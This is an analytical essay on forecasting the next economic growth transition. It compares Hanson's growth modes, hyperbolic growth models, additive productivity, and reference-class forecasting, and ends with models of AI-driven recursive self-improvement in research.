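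In his 2004 essay, Hanson forecasts a new mode within about seven more doublings, or 70 years. By his count, industry had already completed a little over nine doublings, compared with seven and a half for farming and nine for hunting. Seven more would bring industry to 16, the total for animal brains, so the deadline appears to come from the only mode that does not describe an economy.

### Hanson's own tests

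In *Testing My Growth Model*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed two tests. The first is that within about a century, the economy should change over no more than five years to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. A reader complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check it. A gradual rise to 10% growth over several decades would still contradict the forecast.

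The second test is whether there was a sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, as many archaeologists had said. Hanson reasoned that if foraging was a single mode, there should have been no such break, and growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to nearly its full farming rate 5,000 years ago. He cited evidence that hunters in South Africa used stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites.

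These finds suggest that new techniques appeared gradually, but they do not show how fast the population or its output grew. They also fit Hanson's model less well than he implied. With the values in his table, farming accounts for 10% of the change in the growth rate by about 6000 BC and 90% by about 3700 BC, so the modeled transition took 2,400 years, which is too short to match an acceleration spread over 95,000 years.

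In the Overcoming Bias comments, one reader hoped Hanson would announce future tests before seeing the data. Another wondered whether the estimates of world product were themselves derived by assuming exponential growth. This is a serious problem for the hunting era, where the model depends on two prehistoric population estimates. Hanson took them from a genetic study that could not reject exponential growth between two million and 10,000 BC, a weaker result than finding that growth was exponential.

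### The missing cause

Roodman describes Hanson's model as unlike anything else in the literature. He points out that a sum of exponentials follows from a particular set of equations for economic growth, but that Hanson does not use those equations to justify it. Taken literally, the model implies that the processes behind farming and industry were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice.

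For industry, this reading fails even within recorded history. If the 15-year mode made up half of world product in 1903, it would have been worth less than one person's subsistence income in about 1415. Amounts smaller than that do not correspond to any real economic activity.

In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman also wrote that few authors in this field, Hanson included, had systematically measured how well their models fit. Without an explicit account of the errors, it is hard to say how much a small improvement in fit is worth.

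Hanson suggested causes for the growth modes. Farming best fits a literal reading of the modes, because populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown for several thousand years before they became dominant. For industry, he looked for something that had grown at the later rate before the whole economy did, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double. The industrial growth mode might therefore be a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who publish their results.

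He called this evidence weak. The number of journals had not grown at a constant rate either, since it doubled only every 30 years between 1650 and 1750. Other measures of science grew at different rates, with the number of important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so it was easy to find one that matched.

Faster modes may not have begun earlier because each needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work. Farming might have needed enough hunters, and industry enough farmers. Within a mode, as Econlib quotes him, innovators use up the easiest ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas. If these two effects roughly balance, growth stays steady until the economy is large enough for the next mode.

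This could explain why growth would come in steps, but not why the steps should be of similar size. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, finds no unifying explanation for the two changes and notes that none of the proposed causes of the industrial revolution is clearly something that happened only twice. Cold Takes likewise sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or growth rates, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. It may be reasonable for a reader who has no better information, but the guess should carry the wide ranges above, because nothing known about the causes would narrow them.

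### Changes that were not new modes

The 2004 essay claims that most big changes, even language, cities and steam engines, belong to one growth mode or another without starting a new one, and that only a handful of causes have started new modes. Hanson leaves computing off his list for this reason.

This is a useful warning against treating every important technology as the start of a new era. It also raises a difficulty that Finney pointed out when he reposted the essay. Hanson had argued in earlier work that the world economy is slow to absorb even very widely used technologies such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to push growth quickly into a much faster mode. Finney asked how Hanson reconciled this with a forecast in which some computer technology causes such a jump.

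Hanson's earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), used the supply of and demand for investment to suggest that fast growth might begin in about 150 years. His extrapolation from growth modes, from the same month, gave about 50 years. The two estimates differed by about a century, although both methods allowed for a much faster economy.

The essay contains a partial answer to Finney. Hanson argued that cheaper energy or land could not produce such a jump, because people spend only a small share of their income on them, whereas about 70% of world income pays for human labour. Computers had mostly made workers more productive, so growth still depended on the number of workers. Machines that could do nearly everything people do would remove that limit, since factories can produce machines much faster than people can raise children. On this account, the computers of 2004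 still needed people to work with them, so they did not start a new mode.

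## A single accelerating curve instead of separate transitions

Hanson's growth modes are stretches of steady growth separated by jumps. Other authors fit a single equation without jumps to the same long record, and treat farming and industry as small deviations from one accelerating curve. In their view, a forecaster can extend only that curve, because there is no series of transitions to extrapolate.

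### Why any positive B leads to infinity

For an economy or population of size y, Roodman's equation can be written as:

growth rate = s · y^B

Each time y doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long, or about 68% as long if B is 0.55. When the first doubling takes T years, the whole endless series of doublings takes:

T / (1 − 1/2^B)

This total is finite whenever B is above 0, because 1/2^B is then less than 1. When B is 0.55, the total is a little over three times the length of the first doubling.

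With a small B, the economy still becomes infinite, but later. An economy that now grows by 3% a year would become infinite in about 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55, and 333 years if B is 0.1.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer proposed a cause for this pattern in a 1993 paper on population growth since one million BC. Anyone may have a useful idea, so a population twice as large should produce about twice as many. An idea, unlike a plough, can be used by everyone at once. Better techniques raise output, the extra output feeds more children, and the larger population produces ideas faster still.

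In the simplest version of the model, output is A · P^α, where A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent α is below 1 because more people have to share the same land. Kremer made two assumptions:

- Technology grows at a rate proportional to population, g · P.
- Income per head always returns to subsistence, because people have more surviving children whenever it rises above that level.

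The second assumption means that population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Population's growth rate is therefore g · P/(1 − α), which is proportional to population, so B is 1. Roodman reports that Kremer's regression on population data up to 1960 gave a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. If each idea makes the next one harder to find, B is lower but can still be above 0.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, also had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. This ranking supports a link between population and invention, and it draws on several separate cases instead of the single case in a world series. But the cases are few, and the regions differed in climate and in the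 plants and animals available to farmers. The comparison also does not show whether growth sped up smoothly or in bursts.

Roodman generalized the feedback to an economy with several inputs. His explanation for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If people reinvest enough in one generation to double all four inputs, output rises to 4, because doubling the first three doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. The next generation reinvests four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and, if the pattern continues, 49-fold in the third.

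Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman found that if every input responds to output, growth is almost never steady, and the inputs either explode or decay. Acceleration therefore doesn't need a special event, such as an industrial revolution, to start it. But it can't continue if resources run out. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

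### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, an article published in *Science* in 1960, fitted a curve of this form to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Mora and Amiot were his students. They argued that people, unlike most organisms, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a faster rate. Their best fit was:

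population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The curve becomes infinite 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the fitted date had a margin of error of more than five years. Still, the curve matched the actual figures in the table well for three decades. Those figures are UN estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
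|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The date has passed. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* puts world population at about 8.3 billion and cites a UN projection that it will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Accounts differ on when the forecast failed because some use the growth rate and others use the number of people. According to Roodman, population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year. The curve's growth rate that year was only 1.7%, so population was growing faster than the curve. By 1980 the curve's rate had reached 2.1%, while actual growth had slowed to about 1.8%. Population was still above the curve, but the gap gradually closed. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the curve in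 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it began to fall behind in about 1993.

The main reason was that people had fewer children. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, hygiene and food supply had driven earlier growth by keeping more children alive, and that families chose to have fewer children as survival improved. Contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change.

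Population would soon have fallen behind the curve even without this change. From 1987 onwards, keeping up with it required growth of more than 2.5% a year, the rate De Long gives for people with ample food. By 2020 it required 14% a year.

In Kremer's terms, extra output stopped producing extra people. This alone does not rule out an accelerating economy, because a richer society can spend more on research per person. The curve might therefore describe output better than it describes population.

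### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman's 2020 paper on world product adds two terms to the equation, which in simplified form becomes:

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten skills. The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. A plague that reduces output also slows later growth, because growth depends on the size of the economy. Roodman then looked for the parameter values that make the recorded history most probable, calculating the probability of each figure for world product given the one before it.

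Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05). In simulations starting in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The probability that it never does is about 10^−69.

That tiny number applies only if the equation is right and continues to describe the world. In the model, output avoids reaching infinity only if shocks drive it so low that the steady losses outweigh growth, and output in 2019 was far above that level. Roodman calls the result implausible and notes that it conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse.

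The table shows how the result changes with the data.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World product, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early figures reduced by up to a factor of 2.7 | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures raised by up to a factor of 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World product, one million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World product, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
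| De Long's world product, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | About 0.5 | 2175 |

B is above 0 in every row, and large errors in the early figures hardly change the date at which the curve reaches infinity. But the checks for such errors shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they can't show whether growth came in bursts. The date is much more sensitive to recent growth. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moves it from 2031 to 2047. The date based on De Long's series has already passed.

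If world product were on course to become infinite in 2047, with a B of 0.55, it would have grown by about 6.5% in 2019 and 8% in 2025. Actual growth has averaged less than 4% a year since 2000.

The model also underestimates growth during the industrial revolution. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than on 95% of them. He repeated the test for other dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the four most recent figures, all since 1990, were at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the chance of three given consecutive results all exceeding the 90th percentile would be about one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern.

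When the data start in one million BCE, the fitted model gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, and growth takes off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that people may be living in the rare history that took off, or that the model leaves out something important. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language had changed how ideas spread by then.

### Whether the early data show any acceleration

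Garfinkel argues that the figures before 1500 are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration, and that the regional surges found by archaeologists suggest separate episodes. When he fitted the equation to world population up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. This includes 0, so population could have been growing exponentially, but he gave the result little weight because the data are unreliable.

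Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours the single curve, replied with a simpler calculation. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700 and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have grown about 13,000-fold by 1 CE. De Long's figures imply that it grew only about 50-fold, so growth must have sped up. Christiano accepted that the argument depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE and on where the comparison ends. If the economy only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, growth at that rate would have been 100-fold before 1 CE, much closer to De Long's 50-fold.

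A correction within the margin of error would remove the acceleration before 1500 from De Long's population series. The series gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. If the middle figure were 231 million, all three would lie on one exponential curve. That figure is 36% higher than De Long's, and Roodman adopts an error range of 75% either way for that date. The data before 1500 are therefore too uncertain to distinguish steady growth from gradual acceleration, or either of them from a series of bursts that average out.

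Growth clearly sped up between 1500 and 1800, but the cause is uncertain. Garfinkel notes that potatoes and maize from the Americas helped to feed the Old World's larger population. If this exchange of crops was a unique event, it obscures how fast the economy would otherwise have grown. The details are also doubtful. Garfinkel recalls that estimates of China's population still differed by as much as 15% in the 1970s.

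Data series for regions that had little contact with one another could provide separate tests, but Roodman found the data inadequate. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone changes little, and the main source for the Americas gives figures for only seven dates up to and including 1500.

The single curve fits best in the period with the weakest data. From 1820 onwards, when the data are much better, growth is first faster than the curve predicts and then slower.

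### Simplicity against historical detail

Christiano also defends the single curve on grounds of simplicity. A model with more adjustable parameters can take more forms, and a forecaster must divide belief among all of them before looking at the data. Suppose each parameter could have ten distinguishable values. A curve with three parameters has 1,000 versions, and a model with eight, like Hanson's, has 100 million. If both models start out equally credible, each version of the larger one starts out a hundred-thousandth as credible as each version of the smaller one. The larger model's better fit to the data has to make up that difference.

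Preferring simpler explanations is a sound principle, but defenders of the single curve have to complicate it to explain why growth stopped accelerating after 1960. Garfinkel also thinks that historical knowledge should count for at least as much as simplicity. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants and muscles, and hardly anyone in them did organized research. Modern countries with similar populations grow at very different rates, and growth can surge when a country replaces bad institutions, so population size cannot fully explain growth.

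Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, because if seven conditions affect growth and each changes at its own time, their combined effect changes gradually. Garfinkel replied that the conditions did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why, and that some of them caused others. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in a country with cheap coal.

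Christiano accepts that farming could have caused a real break. The supply of food people produce grows faster than the supply they find, so total growth speeds up once produced food becomes a large share of the total. He sees no comparably clear reason for a break at the industrial revolution. He thinks it mainly led growth to raise incomes instead of population, while total output stayed on its earlier course. Roodman's tests are evidence against the claim about total output, which was above that course in 1820, 1870 and 1913.

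The alternative Garfinkel finds most likely is that growth within each era was irregular but could not exceed a rough maximum, which rose from one era to the next. He does not claim that history consists of neat exponentials either.

### The need for a stated error model

Roodman objected that neither side had said what would count as a bad fit. Suppose an author writes population as f(t) + e, where f is the proposed curve and e is the error. Without limits on the errors, every curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because e can be whatever the difference is. The author has to state how large the errors should be and whether each should resemble the one before. A long run of errors in the same direction then shows that the curve has the wrong shape.

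Roodman's model meets this requirement, so he could detect its failures after 1800. He says Kremer is the only earlier author he found who had tested such a model properly. Roodman also accepts that growth may have come in episodes, but says he has seen no simple set of equations that produces a series of them. Economists do have models of a single change from farming to industry, and some of these also explain why birth rates later fell.

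He also thought Garfinkel had chosen too narrow a target. Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Any B above 0 leads to infinity, so evidence against a B of 1 doesn't rule out a singularity. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5, for example, excludes Kremer's value but includes many positive ones. The size of B still matters for forecasting, because a B of 0.1 would put infinity centuries away.

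Roodman also pointed out that separate modes still lead to a singularity if each one is much faster than the last. In one example, the next mode doubles output every two weeks, every mode lasts nine doublings, and each is a hundred times as fast as the one before. The next mode then lasts 18 weeks and its successor about 30 hours. All the later modes together take less than half an hour, so output becomes infinite about four months after the next mode begins. This follows only if the sequence continues by the same rule. Garfinkel's version, with its irregular eras and rough maximums, doesn't require another era.

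Cold Takes argues that the data fit acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that strong evidence for separate modes would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century. Christiano treats accelerations as random events, with some chance of another each time output doubles, and sums up the prospect as "maybe, maybe not". On this view, recent decades count for more than their length suggests. World product has doubled about three times since 1960 without growth speeding up, while in early history three doublings took thousands of years.

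### Productivity that grows by a constant amount

On a third reading, growth between breaks doesn't accelerate or even keep a constant percentage rate. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity rises by about the same amount each year, rather than growing exponentially as economists usually assume. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. A constant yearly increase corresponds to a B of −1 in the equation.

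If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first. By 1987 productivity had doubled, so the same gain was 1.25%, and after 60 years it was 1%. Additive growth like this predicts the slowdown that has puzzled economists.

Jones and colleagues compared the two models using American data from 1890 to 2022. For each year, they estimated the current trend from earlier figures and forecast productivity ten years ahead. They began with 90% of their confidence in the exponential model and shifted it according to how well each model had forecast. The data were inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end almost all their confidence was in the additive model, whose average squared error was less than half the exponential model's. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined. They do not claim that productivity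 follows an exactly straight line, and they accept that a model that accelerates less than the exponential one could also fit.

The yearly gain changed once in the American data, rising more than threefold around 1930, when new technologies such as electric power came into large-scale use. Philippon's earlier work, which Jones and colleagues cite, puts two further breaks at about 1650 and 1830. On this account, all the lasting acceleration comes from the breaks, and percentage growth slows between them.

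A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can closely follow an accelerating curve, so the breaks alone do not refute the single curve. The long straight stretch since 1930 is better evidence against it. Jones and colleagues did not test a hyperbola, but a hyperbola would bend upwards even more than the exponential curve, which produced poor forecasts.

Their finding also conflicts with Kremer's first assumption. World population has roughly quadrupled since 1930, so under that assumption the growth rate of technology should have quadrupled too. In the United States, productivity rose by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth fell. But world product also depends on the amount of labour and capital, so steady gains in productivity do not by themselves determine how it grows.

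### Whether the transitions are a kind

If a single feedback between people, ideas and output has operated throughout history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions share a cause with each other and with all the uneventful centuries around them. The two revolutions would then be periods when growth ran above the curve, not a distinct kind of event, and a forecaster could learn no more from studying them than from studying the whole curve. The forecast would depend on whether the feedback still operates, and the fall in birth rates has broken the link from output to population.

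In Garfinkel's account, the transitions are real events with different causes. The reasons farmers could accumulate capital explain little about coal or organized research, so neither the agricultural nor the industrial transition helps predict the size of the next one. Christiano's random accelerations form a looser class. Past cases could help estimate how often growth speeds up, but not by how much.

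The breaks in productivity might form one kind, since each raised the yearly gain, but they don't match the usual list of transitions. The series begins long after farming began, has two breaks where most authors count one industrial revolution, and has none for computing. The gaps between breaks are 180 and 100 years. If the gaps had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next break would have come around 1986, but the American data show no lasting rise in the yearly gain then.

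## What the historical pattern adds to knowledge of causes

A forecaster who doubts that the transitions share a cause can still ask how much weight to give their record alongside other evidence. Forecasting researchers distinguish an outside view, a prediction based on how similar cases turned out, from an inside view, a prediction based on the causes at work in the case itself. Hanson and Roodman took outside views when they extrapolated the growth record. Someone who asks whether machines could take over scientific research, and what would follow, takes an inside view.

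### The reference class problem

An outside view takes a frequency from a set of past cases, called a reference class. The logician John Venn noted in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that every person and event belongs to many classes. He imagined that life in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, because few English people have tuberculosis. A doctor advising John Smith, an Englishman with the disease, would reach opposite conclusions depending on which class the doctor used.

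The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira would be a better class than either of Venn's, if there were enough of them. But each further detail about Smith leaves fewer cases, until the class contains only Smith.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He proposed that probabilities are always relative to something, so Smith has one chance as an Englishman and another as a patient. This removes the puzzle of what his real chance is, but the doctor still has to choose which one to act on.

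Forecasts of the next transition have the same problem, since they depend on whether past transitions are counted per year or per doubling of world product. De Long's figures from 10,000 BC to 2000 cover two transitions, or one every 6,000 years. If a transition is equally likely in every year, the chance of another between 2026 and 2100 is about 1%. Between 10,000 BC and 2000, world product doubled almost 17 times, or about eight times per transition. If a transition is equally likely in every doubling, and the economy grows by 2.5% a year, the chance of another by 2100 is about 27%.

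*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a philosophy paper from 2025, argues that choosing a reference class is less of a problem when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, as with a program that scores thousands of patients. The forecaster can then use statistical methods to compare predictions with outcomes in many overlapping groups and correct the predictions. These methods cannot determine the right class for a single case, such as the next technological transition.

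### Why outside views work for building projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who began the research on outside views with Amos Tversky, took his best-known example from his own experience. In the 1970s he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

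Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, described a routine version of the method in 2006. From the records of 46 rail projects, he calculated that planners who wanted to keep the risk of an overrun to one in five should add 57% to their basic estimate. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh had a basic estimate of £255 million, or £320 million with their own allowance for risk. Flyvbjerg's method gave £400 million. The line opened in 2014 at a cost of about £776 million, so the outside-view estimate was closer than the promoters' but still far too low.

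Rail projects share features that cause overruns, such as difficult ground and optimistic promoters, and planners can look up how each project turned out. No comparable record exists for technological transitions, because nobody noted the occasions when growth might have sped up but did not.

The number of cases matters too. If the next case comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, the chance that it falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1). This is about 4% for 46 rail projects, but 50% for three transitions and 67% for two, even if the transitions are of one kind. Including older transitions would make the sample larger, but Hanson warned in IEEE Spectrum that their existence and relevance become more speculative the further back one looks.

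### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In June 2008, Hanson presented his growth modes as an outside view of the singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered a day later with *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that life must come from death, because waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. Yudkowsky's Plato defends this as an outside view, and dismisses every difference between sleep and death as the sort of excuse managers make for late software. His opponent replies that life could just as well resemble a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself, and the outside view gives no grounds for choosing between the two comparisons.

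Yudkowsky accepted outside views for repeated tasks with similar causes, such as writing textbooks. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message from 2005, he had asked for a record of "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". A new kind of mind has no such record. Farming and industry changed what people did, but brains of the same design made the inventions before and after. A machine that could redesign itself would change the inventor as well, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next. This argument has force because the inventor's design stayed constant through every economic case and would no longer be constant.

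A defender of Hanson's position can reply that transitions have always had new causes. An observer in 1700 could have said that steam engines had nothing in common with wheat, yet growth still sped up. This shows that a new cause need not prevent another acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would be of the usual size. One reader of the dialogue compared Hanson's method to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners.

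In posts from November 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson also argued from the case of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team outstandingly productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He therefore saw little reason to expect a small group of AIs, or a single one, to get far ahead of everyone else.

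Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became part of the competitor itself. The computer mouse, for example, did not give Engelbart a better brain. Hanson wrote that he was not sure he understood this factor and did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams.

Engelbart's case is evidence about whether one group could dominate, which is a different question from how fast the world economy would grow. A commenter on the 2008 dialogue similarly thought that the outside view suits the question of how far a small team will get, but is less suited to how powerful AI can be.

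The two men also measured the past differently. Yudkowsky thought farming "sets too low a standard" for a list of great innovations. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he valued farming because settled life led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. A list based on how quickly people accumulate knowledge might therefore include writing and leave out farming.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, from 2010, Yudkowsky called disputes over which class a case belongs to "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed belief in a singularity with other beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had supposedly come true. Hanson had classed the singularity itself with growth transitions, and so expected one. Yudkowsky adds, in a passage Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, that there are unlimited possible classes and that everyone has a different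 one. In the comments under the 2010 post, Hanson answered that he had offered many arguments besides the extrapolation. He also thought that inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that the real issue is how well grounded their concepts are.

In the comments under *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky described his own forecast as a "qualitative speedup" and gave no rate or date. It is therefore hard to say whether growth of 10% a year would confirm or refute it, whereas Hanson at least stated a doubling time. Yudkowsky had good reasons to doubt the historical class, but someone would have to put numbers into the causal account before it could replace Hanson's forecast.

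### Roodman's case for a small weight

Roodman makes a more modest claim for the outside view, that comparing his fitted curve with other forecasts may be instructive. He does not think the curve should override them. He starts from the inside view that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, which seems to support this view.

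Roodman objects that economists cannot easily explain why growth stays constant. One proposal attributes constant growth to steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person hardly changed. If no one knows what has kept growth steady, we cannot be very sure that it will remain steady. This argument is better than the extrapolation because it does not depend on the curve being right.

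A toy calculation shows what a small weight on the pattern would do. All its inputs are invented. Let a large acceleration mean that world product grows by at least 10% a year for a decade before 2100. The steady-growth forecast gives this a 1% chance, and the pattern-based forecast gives it 90%. If w is the weight on the pattern, the combined chance is:

w × 90% + (1 − w) × 1%

The last column of the table uses a lower weight on the pattern, based on the assumption that the growth seen since 2000 was five times as likely under the steady forecast as under the pattern.

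| Weight on the pattern | Chance of a large acceleration | Chance after counting growth since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 27.7% | 8.0% |

A weight of 1% nearly doubles the chance. With larger weights, the combined chance is close to the weight itself, so it depends almost entirely on how the forecaster chose the weight. Averaging the forecasts of output would not help, because even a tiny weight on a curve that becomes infinite makes the average infinite. Forecasters also lack a large set of similar curves that would show how often such curves keep working, so they have to base the weight on evidence about what could make growth accelerate.

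### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a cause in economic statistics. He asked how easily information, including computing power and software, can replace other inputs. Computing has become much cheaper relative to housing or haircuts. If people and firms can easily substitute it for other things, it makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up. If they cannot, the slowly improving sectors hold growth back, however cheap computing becomes.

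Spending data can show how readily buyers switch to computing as it becomes cheaper, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of computing falls to a quarter of its former level, the standard formula multiplies the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else by 4^(σ − 1). The ratio quadruples if σ is 2, but it halves if σ is 0.5, because buyers then save money on computing and spend it elsewhere. An acceleration of the kind Nordhaus studied requires σ above 1, so computing's share of spending should rise as its price falls.

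He also tested for other signs, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Most of the tests gave no sign that a singularity was near, and the trends that did point towards one were slow.

These tests need no assumption about how farming resembles industry, but they are limited because substitution can change. The computers in Nordhaus's data mostly helped people work, so the tests cannot show how readily firms could replace researchers with machines that do research.

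### Models in which machines do research

Machines that do research could restore Kremer's feedback between output and ideas, because a society can spend its output on machines regardless of its birth rate. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate in this way.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop inside AI research. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They ask whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. For a single loop, this is the same as a B above 0 in Roodman's equation. The condition is that three effects, multiplied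 together, exceed 1:

- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Cunningham and colleagues put the eventual gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort at about 1%. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points increase research effort by another 1%, or about 15% per full point.

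No one has measured the actual gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it by comparing two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6% gain, then to about a third of a percent, and later gains shrink toward zero.

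The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The table varies each assumption and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

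| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Threefold | 15% |
| Tenfold | Threefold | 7% |
| Threefold | Ninefold | 31% |

The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose 2026 estimate covers every stage of building a model. If the estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The ninefold figure is hypothetical, but research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 research note for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

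The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose that training an AI system involves two steps that each take half the computing, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing, the other would still need as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Some better algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power, which takes longer to build. Local opposition has already slowed data-centre construction and contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

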